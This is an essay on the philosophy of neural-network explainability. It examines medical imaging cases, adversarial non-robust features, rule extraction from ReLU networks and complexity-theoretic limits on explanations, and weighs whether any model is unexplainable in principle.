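Several philosophers have blamed the opacity of neural networks on parameters and internal values that have no assigned meaning. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls this property "instrumentality" and concludes that it isn't enough to make a model opaque. His test is to add one property at a time to a small, transparent model and see whether it becomes opaque. A physicist who multiplies volume by density gets a new quantity, mass, but a decision tree that uses mass is no harder to understand than one that uses volume. Scientists routinely use variables that they can't observe directly. Some simple programs also sort data into groups that nobody had named, and people still regard these programs as transparent. When a combination of many inputs is hard to understand, Søgaard attributes the difficulty to the number of inputs.

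Søgaard's argument is convincing for small models. But volume and density already mean something to a physicist, so their product, mass, is easy to understand. A value in the tenth layer of an image network may depend on thousands of pixels, none of which means anything by itself. Søgaard can reply that this is again a matter of size, and he may be right. He has shown that a value without a definition can be harmless, but not that a reader with unlimited time would find a meaning for every large combination. Strict unexplainability requires only that she would sometimes fail.

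The philosopher Ian Ground argues for a difference in kind. In *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts* (2025), a chapter of Anthem Press' *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence, Volume I*, he calls a system "domain homogeneous" if its variables represent facts about the case, such as a customer's circumstances, and a person could in principle go through the same inferential steps as the machine. The million-rule tree would qualify. He calls convolutional networks that classify inputs "domain heterogeneous". An expert can describe such a network's weights and training algorithm, but Ground says that in some senses of "why", there is no available answer to why it reached a decision. He considers this a constitutive fact about these systems, and thinks philosophers who follow Wittgenstein should be "intensely relaxed" about it.

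A person with enough time could repeat a network's multiplications as well as a tree's steps, so the difference must be that each step in the tree is about the customer or the patient. That distinction is sensible, but networks A and B make it doubtful that it separates types of system. Training could produce either network, yet A's internal values are about the edge and brightness of a mass, while B's are blends. Whether a network's steps are about its subject matter depends on its parameters, and someone has to examine them to find out.

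### Sex in photographs of the retina

In the best-known medical cases, researchers looked for what the network was using but couldn't name it. Poplin and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained networks to predict risk factors for heart disease from photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They used about 1.78 million photographs from 284,335 patients for training, then tested the networks on 12,026 other patients from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease.

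One of the risk factors the model predicted was sex, with an AUC of 0.97 on both test sets, where guessing would score 0.5. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. The model's estimates of age in the UK Biobank group were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for guessing the mean age every time. Its estimates of body mass index were hardly better than guessing the mean.

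Poplin and colleagues looked for the cue with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction. Three ophthalmologists examined 100 maps for each risk factor, without knowing what the maps were meant to explain, and ticked the parts of the eye each one highlighted. For systolic blood pressure, 98 per cent of the maps highlighted the blood vessels, which makes medical sense. For sex, 78 per cent highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, 71 per cent highlighted the vessels, and 50 per cent highlighted nothing specific.

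These maps don't give a doctor a rule to apply. "Optic disc" is only a location, and the doctor would also need to know whether to look at the disc's shape, its colour or something else. The maps also came from separate, smaller networks that were less accurate than the ones that produced the 0.97, so they are only indirect evidence of what the larger networks used.

Three years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had replicated the result. Two groups then found a weaker form of the same effect. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, gives their AUC as 0.93 and their accuracy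 as 86.5 per cent, falling to 78.6 per cent on outside data. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, studied a more varied group of eye patients and reached an AUC of 0.80 from photographs. According to the review, the important region was the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision, in Korot and colleagues' study, but the optic disc in Munk and colleagues' study. So the networks may not all use the same cue.

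Part of the cue does have a name. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a logistic regression that uses only measurements an ophthalmologist could make, and which reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. Women's photographs had higher green and blue intensities, a more oval optic disc, and a particular artery closer to the fovea. The same paper notes that there had been few studies of sex differences in such photographs. In 2017, then, nobody could state a rule for telling the sexes apart, but one reason was that few people had looked for one. It is still unclear what accounts for the gap between 0.78 and the networks' best results, especially as the patients differed. It could be further measurements that nobody has tried, finer combinations of the known ones, or something that has no description in medical terms. (Researchers have since also tried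 to train people to make the distinction by eye.)

### Race in X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports a much more thorough search for a cue, and its findings match the race-prediction example in IBM's documentation. The study used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients, who reported their own race. Radiologists widely believed that identifying race from such images was almost impossible. Networks trained and tested on the same collection reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. On X-rays from the other collections, they reached 0.91 to 0.98, so they are unlikely to have relied on a quirk of one hospital.

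Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations. For some, they tried to predict race from the suspected cue without the image. For others, they removed the cue and checked whether the image network could still predict race.

| Suspected cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
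| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from all of them without the image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the image | 0.94–0.96 |

Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images. When they filtered out everything but fine detail, radiologists could not recognise the pictures as X-rays, but networks trained on them still performed well. When they reduced the images to 160 by 160 pixels, the AUC stayed above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels it was above chance. They also divided each image into nine squares. Removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. When they covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, the AUC dropped but was still at least 0.67. They concluded that they could not isolate any specific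 image feature that was responsible.

These tests make a single cue in a single place very unlikely, but they can't rule out every cue, because researchers can only test for cues that somebody has thought of. Many weak cues in different parts of the body, each with an ordinary name, would produce much the same results. Some of the tests were also rough. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible after the clipping, and a body mass index or a list of diagnoses records much less about a person's body than an X-ray does. When they trained a network on a dataset with equal disease distribution, the AUC was only 0.75, which could mean that disease contributes after all, or that balancing the data left fewer images to learn from.

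*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study of heart ultrasound videos, traced race prediction to familiar causes. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, but predicted race less well and did not carry over reliably to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. Ultrasound and X-rays record different things, so this doesn't explain the X-ray result. For X-rays, a determined search by radiologists and computer scientists found no rule, which is stronger evidence for strict unexplainability than the retinal case provides, though not proof.

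### Patterns too faint to see

Everyone who searched for these cues hoped to find something a doctor could recognise once it was pointed out. But image networks also use patterns that people can't see. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people notice no difference, even though the network's label changes.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two categories, which they write as y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the category:

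E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

Here E is the average over all images. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even after the most damaging allowed change to each image, such as a tiny change to every pixel. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both very useful and invisible. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 255. Suppose that half of these values are typically one level above the average picture in cats and one level below it in dogs, and that the other half are the reverse. Each difference is hidden by ordinary variation of about 20 levels. But if one adds up a picture's 3,072 differences from the average, reversing the sign of those where cats are typically darker, the total averages 3,072 for cats and −3,072 for dogs. The total varies by only about 20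 × √3,072, or 1,109, if the pixels vary independently (in real photographs they don't). Its sign then identifies the animal more than 99 per cent of the time. Shifting each value by two levels, too little to notice, can turn a cat's total into a dog's.

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They took a training picture, perhaps of a dog, picked a target category at random, perhaps "cat", and altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". To a person, the whole resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent for guessing.

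In a harder version, the target label depended on the original category, so every dog might be relabelled "cat". A network that learned what the pictures visibly showed would call every dog in the test a cat. The new network still classified 43.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly. It must therefore have learned from the invisible alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs.

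Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to training. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any signal that helps, and a tail or ears have no special status. They conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to humans and faithful to the model. If they are right, such models are close to strictly unexplainable.

Their experiments don't quite support that conclusion, because a pattern that people can't see may still have a simple description. The invented cat feature is a list of 3,072 plus and minus signs. A person with a calculator could check it on any picture without running a network, though not by eye. People may also be able to see some of these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) cites an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial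 images. For most of the images, they chose correctly well above chance. But picking from a set of labels is much easier than stating the rule behind them.

Later researchers have disagreed about what these patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used several methods to train networks on data that contained only the non-robust patterns. On the Tiny-ImageNet image collection, these patterns gave 64.5 per cent of the accuracy of full images when training used labels, but only 14.1 per cent when the network learned by restoring noisy images. Robust features gave over 86 per cent in both cases. Li and colleagues therefore regard non-robust patterns as shortcuts that suit one way of training, rather than as real properties of what the images show. An ordinary classifier uses these patterns whether or not they are real, so the dispute matters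 less for explaining it.

Not every adversarial example depends on these predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues already allowed for exceptions, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the examples that exploit the patterns from "adversarial bugs" that don't. Even when nobody is attacking the network, the patterns can mislead standard models on unmodified photographs, according to *Natural Jammers* (2026). *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that they are also common in medical images.

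Gorton and Lewis offer an explanation that would make the patterns less mysterious. When a layer stores many features in few units, their directions overlap, so a change in one feature produces a small false reading in others. Suppose the direction for fur overlaps by 0.05 with the directions of forty other features. Raising one of those features by 0.2 adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the reading for fur, which the network can cancel by subtracting a small constant. Raising all forty by 0.2 adds 0.4. An attacker can do this with a change that looks like noise because it mixes small pushes on unrelated features. On this account, the new networks in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment learned from mixtures of individually useful features, some of which might have names.

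Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has units, makes the network easier to fool. They used small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. The more features a network packed into its units, the easier it generally was to fool, and training it to resist adversarial changes reduced the packing. For a real image network they have only indirect evidence, since nobody can yet measure superposition there directly or change it to see what happens. They also can't say how much of the vulnerability to adversarial changes superposition accounts for.

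## Rewriting a network as rules, and the limits on short explanations

We can often rewrite a network as a list of if-then rules with exactly the same outputs, even when nobody can name what the network responds to. This works when the network's units, like the edge unit, are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace a negative result with zero. A ReLU's output is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Once we know which units are above their thresholds, or "on", only weighted sums remain, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

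### Two inputs and two hidden units

Take the pneumonia patients again, with a for age in decades above or below 60, and r for breathing rate in steps of five above or below 20 breaths a minute. This time the model has two hidden units, meaning units that sit between the inputs and the output (the parameters are invented):

h₁ = max(0, a + r)

h₂ = max(0, r − 1)

score = h₁ + h₂ − 3

As before, a score above zero means "high risk". The unit h₁ is on when a + r is above zero, which in ordinary units means that the patient's age plus twice her breathing rate is over 100. The unit h₂ is on when she breathes more than 25 times a minute. If both are on, the score is (a + r) + (r − 1) − 3, or a + 2r − 4, and this is above zero when her age plus four times her breathing rate is over 180. The other combinations work out in the same way:

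| Age + 2 × breathing rate | Breathing rate | Score | "High risk" if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or less | 25 or less | −3 | never |
| Over 100 | 25 or less | a + r − 3 | age + 2 × rate is over 130 |
| 100 or less | Over 25 | r − 4 | rate is over 40 |
| Over 100 | Over 25 | a + 2r − 4 | age + 4 × rate is over 180 |

An 80-year-old who breathes 30 times a minute belongs in the bottom row, because 80 + 60 is 140. That row's formula gives her a score of 2 + 4 − 4 = 2. The network gives the same result, since h₁ is 4, h₂ is 1, and 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. Where two rows meet, their formulas give the same score, so either row works for a borderline patient.

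Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that the same conversion exists for every ReLU network that passes values only forwards, including convolutional ones. Each pattern of on and off units has one linear formula, which one can find by running the network on an input, deleting the units that are off, and multiplying out the remaining weights. The conditions for each pattern are also weighted sums, so a decision tree can test them one after another and apply the right formula at the end. Each test may weigh several measurements at once, unlike the questions in an ordinary clinical tree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) gives an algorithm that automates this conversion for networks that control machines. If a network also multiplies internal values together, the formulas contain products of inputs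 and are no longer linear.

Villani and McBurney call the resulting trees "white-box" and claim that computing one lets people "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". This claim is fair for a table with four rows. They also note that finding and storing all the regions is difficult. For most networks, this difficulty rules out comprehension.

### Counting the rules

With two inputs, every patient is a point on a sheet of paper. Each hidden unit in the first layer draws a straight line across the sheet, separating the patients for whom the unit is on from those for whom it is off. Each region between the lines has its own rule. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the regions by adding one line at a time. A blank sheet is one region. If a new line crosses m earlier lines at m different points, those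 points divide it into m + 1 segments, and each segment splits one region in two. So n lines make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, which is 4 for two lines and 5,051 for a hundred.

With d inputs, the lines become flat boundaries in d dimensions, and the maximum for one hidden layer of n units is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For 100 units and ten inputs, this comes to about 1.9 × 10¹³. Once there are at least as many inputs as units, every combination of on and off is possible, and 100 units can give 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. At a minute per rule, reading 5,051 rules takes ten or eleven working days. Reading the list for ten inputs would take about 37 million years without a break.

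According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), these figures are maximums that a network reaches only if its boundaries are in general position. For two inputs, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three cross at the same point. Most of the rules may also never be used, since a hospital that takes 10,000 X-rays a year can use at most 10,000 of them in that year.

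In deeper networks, each layer splits the regions left by the previous layer, as *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes. The number of rules then depends partly on how a region is defined. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in the literature that are not equivalent. One example in the paper is a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. Seven patterns of on and off units occur, so a mechanical conversion would produce seven rules, but three are enough: the output is 0 if x is zero or less and y is zero or more, −x if x is positive and y is larger than x, and −y in all other cases.

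Such simplifications can be very hard to find in larger networks. Stargalla and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no algorithm can count the regions exactly in a time that stays manageable as networks grow, even with one hidden layer. With two or more hidden layers, it is hard in the same sense even to tell whether a network has more than one region, that is, whether it does anything more complicated than a single weighted sum.

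### Rules about pixels

The rules in the four-row table are about age and breathing, whereas an image network's rules are about pixels. Suppose a network takes an X-ray of 50,176 brightness values and has one hidden layer of 100 units. Each of its rules has 100 conditions, one per unit, and each condition compares a weighted sum of all 50,176 values with a threshold. One rule therefore contains more than five million coefficients, and might begin "if 0.013 times the brightness of pixel 1, minus 0.002 times the brightness of pixel 2…".

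To check these conditions on an image, a person would have to do the same multiplications as the network's hidden layer, so the conditions are not rules in the narrow sense that strict unexplainability requires. The conversion may even remove terms that a doctor could have used. For example, Network A's unit for the irregularity of a mass's edge would appear in the list of rules only as sums of brightness values.

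Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, writes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can in principle convert an AI system into "if" statements, but this makes the system readable, not understandable. The conversion alone therefore doesn't settle whether any network is strictly unexplainable.

### The shortest program

A list of rules can be far longer than the network it came from. A network with two inputs and 100 hidden units has 401 parameters (three for each hidden unit, plus 100 weights and a constant for the output) and up to 5,051 rules. With ten inputs, it has 1,201 parameters and up to 19 trillion rules. This is possible because the rules share parameters. Pascanu and colleagues describe the network as compressing the structure of a complicated function. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) show in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU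 Networks* that M units are enough to represent a decision tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

The number of rules is therefore a poor measure of how complicated a model is. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how the model is written down. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f.

For example, suppose the million-rule tree checks the same twenty yes-or-no features on every path. If it labels a patient "high risk" whenever at least eleven answers are yes, one line of code can replace the whole tree. If someone instead chose each label by tossing a coin, the shortest program would almost certainly have to store every label, which takes about 2²⁰ bits, one for each endpoint. The two trees have the same number of rules but very different Kolmogorov complexities.

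The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length lets a program in one language run in another. A more serious difficulty is that no algorithm can compute K(f) for every function. K(f) is at most the length of any program that computes f, but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists. A network's parameters likewise give only an upper limit on K(f).

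### Why a shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to derive a limit on explanations. Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates it on the same inputs. An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is no larger than some limit k, which stands for how much a person can take in. Rao's theorem is that if

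K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the choice of programming language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

To prove this, suppose the explanation g matched the model f on every input. Then f and g would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not exceed K(g). This contradicts our assumption that K(f) is larger than K(g).

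The theorem is sound, but it guarantees only that a shorter explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input. Suppose that the twenty-question tree follows the rule about eleven yeses except for 1,000 combinations of answers, chosen at random, where it gives the opposite label. Even the shortest list of these exceptions takes about 11,500 bits. An explanation that omits them is much shorter than the model and, as the theorem requires, sometimes wrong, but only for 1,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations, or about one in a thousand. If no patient ever has one of those combinations, the explanation will match the model for every patient.

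Rao goes further and concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error all at once. This would follow only if the error grew as models became more complex. But Rao proves only that the error on the worst input is at least the smallest possible difference between two outputs. That bound is the same whether the model is slightly or vastly more complex than the explanation, so it can't support a general claim about how large the error will be.

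*The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on Rao's paper, accepts that the disagreement may fall only on inputs that don't matter. Its example is a model for retinal scans that behaves oddly only on combinations of measurements that no real eye could have. A simple explanation could then match the model for every patient a clinic sees, but it might stop matching under a new kind of camera, a new group of patients or a deliberate attack. Adversarial examples show that nobody can identify the dangerous inputs just by looking for strange ones.

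Another of Rao's theorems concerns the inputs that actually occur. Suppose that the outputs change smoothly with the inputs, and that the explanation may have an average error of δ. We can build such an explanation by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and giving one output for each box. In a space of d dimensions, the number of boxes grows roughly as (1/δ)ᵈ. If real inputs have a thousand measurements but vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. If δ is 0.1 and we ignore constants, the number of boxes falls from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰. Ten billion boxes are still too many for anyone to read, though there may be much shorter explanations that don't use boxes.

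### Whether short means understandable

Rao's theorem applies only to explanations that predict the model's outputs. In the network with two hidden units, the score never falls when the breathing rate rises. This statement is shorter than the network and true for every patient, and it can't disagree with any output because it doesn't predict one. A doctor might learn a lot from it. It explains the model, in Nyrup and Robinson's sense, to anyone who needs to infer whether a higher breathing rate could lower the score.

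The theorem also uses shortness as a measure of understandability, but a very short program can be useless as an explanation. Some networks learn chess or Go by playing against themselves, given only the rules. The training program and the random numbers it used describe the finished network completely, since anyone could rerun the training and get the same parameters. A few thousand lines of code can therefore describe a network with millions of parameters. If the limit k is large enough to allow that much code, the program is an interpretable explanation with no error by Rao's definition, even though reading it wouldn't help a player understand why the network sacrificed a bishop.

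Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an interpretable explanation. Even its necessity depends on the vocabulary. A radiologist needs two words for "irregular edge", while a program that finds irregular edges in a grid of brightness values may be very long. In a programming language with "irregular edge" built in, the program would be short too. In Kolmogorov complexity, the difference between the two languages counts as a constant. Rao considers this constant negligible for sufficiently complex functions, but it could easily be larger than the whole explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the related point that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's frame of reference. It therefore separates the complexity of describing how a model's parts fit together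 from the complexity of interpreting each part.

### Yampolskiy's argument from compression

Yampolskiy argues that some decisions are unexplainable, meaning that no explanation of them is both fully accurate and comprehensible. His example is a mortgage lender's network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred, with the network's weights, would not be very useful to anyone. An explanation that mentions only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the decision.

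Yampolskiy then compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file without losing information. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give every N-bit string its own shorter version. Since a string of bits can encode any model together with its input, he infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both complete and simpler than the model.

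The counting argument correctly shows that some strings resist compression, but not that any trained model is among them. Unlike coin tosses, which produce incompressible strings, training produces parameters that fit patterns in data, and the self-taught chess network is a large model with a short description. Yampolskiy objects that an AI system that restricted itself to decisions it could explain would make worse decisions. This assumes that the best decision sometimes has no short explanation, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The mortgage example is more convincing, but its hundred facts are all readable, so it describes only shallow unexplainability.

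Yampolskiy's later survey with Brcic, *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), lists unexplainability as not proven. According to the survey, the argument for it treats an explanation as a proof and doesn't specify what the explanation's accuracy is measured against. That omission matters because researchers measure faithfulness in many ways, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that the same explanation can be faithful by one criterion and unfaithful by another. Brcic and Yampolskiy hold that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is a full record of the computation that produced it, or something equivalent. By that standard, a hospital using the 500-tree forest would have to give each patient a record of up to 5,000 comparisons.

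### Large models and simple functions

Neither Rao nor Yampolskiy rules out that a very large model could compute a simple function. Rao proves that any function with a short program has a perfect explanation of the same length. The output of a network with a billion parameters could depend on only three of them. Researchers have also found a trained network that runs a short algorithm.

Suzuki and Wang get around this problem by starting from the task instead of the model. They ask for a completely faithful explanation, meaning one from which a program could calculate, for any input, the probability that the system gives to each possible output. They then prove that, apart from small terms,

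average log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ average C(Y|X)

Here C(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output Y from the input X. Perplexity is a standard measure of how little probability a model gives to correct outputs, and its logarithm is roughly the number of bits still needed to identify the correct output given the model's probabilities. The explanation provides the probabilities and the extra bits select the output, so together they amount to a program for Y, which can't be shorter than the shortest one. If correct outputs take 10,000 bits on average, and 2,000 bits are still needed given a good model's probabilities, a complete explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits.

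Suzuki and Wang conclude that, for complex tasks, people should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. But 8,000 bits is only about 1,000 characters of text, or half a page. The bound rules out a readable explanation only when outputs are so complex that the difference runs to millions of bits, as it might for systems that generate long texts or detailed pictures. It rules out almost nothing for a classifier, because a program a few bits long can print either label for an X-ray, "tumour" or "no tumour", however hard it is to work out which is correct. For classifiers, the remaining limit is Rao's theorem, which applies to a particular model only if K(f) is large, and nobody has a general method for determining whether it is.

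## Whether any model is unexplainable in principle

The claim that nobody could read rules off a model, even in principle, could mean that no rules exist, that none exist in domain terms, that none are short enough for a person to grasp, or that suitable rules exist but no method could find them. Only the reading about domain terms describes something different from shallow unexplainability.

Every model that runs on a digital computer has rules of some kind. There are finitely many possible X-rays with 50,176 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel, although the number has more than 120,000 digits. A table could therefore list every image with the network's label beside it, and each line would be a rule. If strict unexplainability meant having no rules of any kind, no such model would be strictly unexplainable.

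A model is shallowly unexplainable by definition if its rules exist but are too long to grasp, as with the clinical tree that has forty questions on each path. Rao's theorem is also about the length of explanations, so it can't show that a model is strictly unexplainable.

A model can follow a rule that is very hard to find and still be explainable in principle. Suppose someone builds a network that labels a patient "high risk" when at least eleven of twenty yes-or-no answers are yes, and then scrambles its parameters so that nothing inside it resembles a count. A one-line rule describes the network perfectly, but a reader sees only the parameters. With unlimited time, the reader could find the rule by trying every possible rule in order of length and checking each one against the network on all 1,048,576 combinations of answers. No such procedure works for Kolmogorov complexity in general,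 because some programs run forever, but checking a list of conditions always finishes. The obstacle is therefore time, as it is for the million-rule tree.

### Rules in a given vocabulary

Whether rules exist in domain terms doesn't depend on time. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to an input x, and let D(x) be the complete description of x in some chosen vocabulary. Rules in that vocabulary can reproduce the model exactly only if

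f(x) = f(x′) whenever D(x) = D(x′)

Suppose the vocabulary for a mass on an X-ray has three yes-or-no terms: irregular edge, brighter than the surrounding tissue, and wider than a centimetre. These terms allow eight descriptions. If the network always gives the same label to masses with the same description, a table of eight lines gives its label for every mass. But if it labels one small, bright, irregular mass malignant and another benign, no rules in these terms can reproduce its labels, however many we write, because the vocabulary doesn't distinguish the two masses.

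With twenty terms, the table could have over a million lines. If the condition holds, the model is then shallowly unexplainable and a patient enough reader could get through the table, but patience doesn't help if the condition fails.

It can also fail partially. Among 1,000 masses with the same description, the network might call 970 malignant and 30 benign. The best rule based on that description would mispredict the network's output for 30 of them, which might be good enough for some purposes.

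Delphi-2M passes this test, so it is no longer a candidate for strict unexplainability. Its inputs are already in ordinary terms, so describing them in those terms loses nothing, and a gigantic table of medical rules would reproduce its predictions. Image networks can fail the test because they can label an adversarial example differently from the original photograph, even though a person would describe both in the same words.

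The result depends on the vocabulary. If we add the brightness of every pixel to the vocabulary, every image network passes. If we allow only the terms that radiologists use today, many networks will probably fail, but this might change next year. A claim that explanation is impossible in principle therefore has to cover every vocabulary that people could learn to use.

People learn new terms from definitions, as with body mass index, or from examples, as when a radiologist learns to recognise an irregular edge. If radiologists learned to see whatever the X-ray networks use to predict race, it would become a domain term. A strictly unexplainable network would have to use features that nobody could learn in either way. A definition with 50,176 coefficients is explicit but too long to use, so anyone who accepts definitions of any length will regard even a network that needs one as shallowly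 unexplainable. A network can be strictly unexplainable only if a term has to be something that a person can recognise or reason with. Strict unexplainability then depends partly on human eyes and brains, much like essential opacity in Humphreys' sense.

Facchini and Termine's "semantic opacity" is close to this version of strict unexplainability. It occurs when the format of a model's information prevents people from giving that information a meaning. The term covers both cases where no clear interpretation exists and cases where one exists but is too difficult for the audience. Only the first kind would be strictly unexplainable.

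Nobody has shown whether human concepts have such a limit. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formulates a "Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism", which holds that people can understand everything that matters for the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems. A weaker version replaces "everything" with "most". The idea resembles the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs given enough time and memory. But the paper leaves the definition of the class and the proof to future work, and acknowledges that the field depends on whether the weaker version is true.

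### Whether networks are already explainable

Some of the dispute comes from people expecting different things of an explanation, according to *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026). Researchers who only want to know which inputs mattered can say that networks are explainable. Those who want to know how the network used the inputs are harder to satisfy, since even methods based on a network's internals don't guarantee that their explanation reflects the operation that produced the decision.

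In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply four existing accounts of scientific explanation to machine learning. In a deductive-nomological explanation, the event follows logically from a law and particular facts. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals (the law) and someone has put a magnet nearby (the fact). An inductive-statistical explanation uses a statistical law to show that the event was probable, as when a patient's BRCA1 mutation explains her breast cancer. A causal-mechanical explanation traces the physical processes that led to the event, and a new-mechanist explanation describes the parts of a system and what each part does.

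None of these accounts limits how complex an explanation can be. If an event follows from a law L and the facts E, and L follows from more detailed laws L₁ to Lₙ, then the event also follows from L₁ to Lₙ together with E. The longer deduction is harder to understand but still valid. Erasmus and colleagues make similar arguments for the other three accounts and conclude that making an explanation more complex never makes the event less explainable.

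Their example is a network that grades the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, from mammograms. Its developers used 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. In testing, it matched the experts' assessments 77 per cent of the time across four grades, and 87 per cent when choosing only between dense and not dense. A deductive explanation of one grade derives it by arithmetic from the network's structure, all its weights, every value in the image, and the general principle that the network outputs the most probable category.

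Erasmus and colleagues agree that few people could learn anything from such a list. In their view, complexity can prevent understanding, which requires an explanation but also depends on the audience. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. An interpretation can cover all or part of the original explanation, either exactly or approximately.

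This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks there is no reason why a network gave a particular grade. But the same type of deduction is available for network B, whose two units blend the edge and the brightness of a mass, and that deduction would never mention edge or brightness. Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right that an explanation always exists, it may be impossible to translate it into a radiologist's terms and still match every grade, so strict unexplainability could still exist.

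In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since every output has something that produced it. Páez considers it false if an explanation has to be a true description that someone can give. Erasmus and colleagues say they mean explanations people can give, so Páez has to show that nobody can give a true one.

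One of Páez's reasons is that many settings of a network's parameters can fit the data equally well, so nobody can verify which one produced an output. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether a hospital is using network A or network B, however many X-rays the network reads, but an engineer with the parameter file can check which one it is. Páez also says that there is no direct access to the hidden layers, which is untrue for anyone who runs the network on their own computer and saves the intermediate values.

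A better objection is that a network's weights aren't laws. For the philosopher Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive account, a law has to be general and can't just summarise particular facts. Páez points out that a list of weights describes one artefact built for one purpose. The list may cover an enormous or even infinite number of possible mammograms, but it's still a statement about a particular object, like a statement about which keys open a particular lock. However, a locksmith can explain why a key fits by describing the pins, without citing a law of nature. Páez's objection therefore shows that Hempel's account fits networks poorly, but not that networks have no explanations.

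He is also right about the statistical account. If a network grades most mammograms correctly, we can expect the next grade to be correct, but this doesn't explain how the network reached it. Erasmus and colleagues use the account to explain the network's accuracy, which is a different question.

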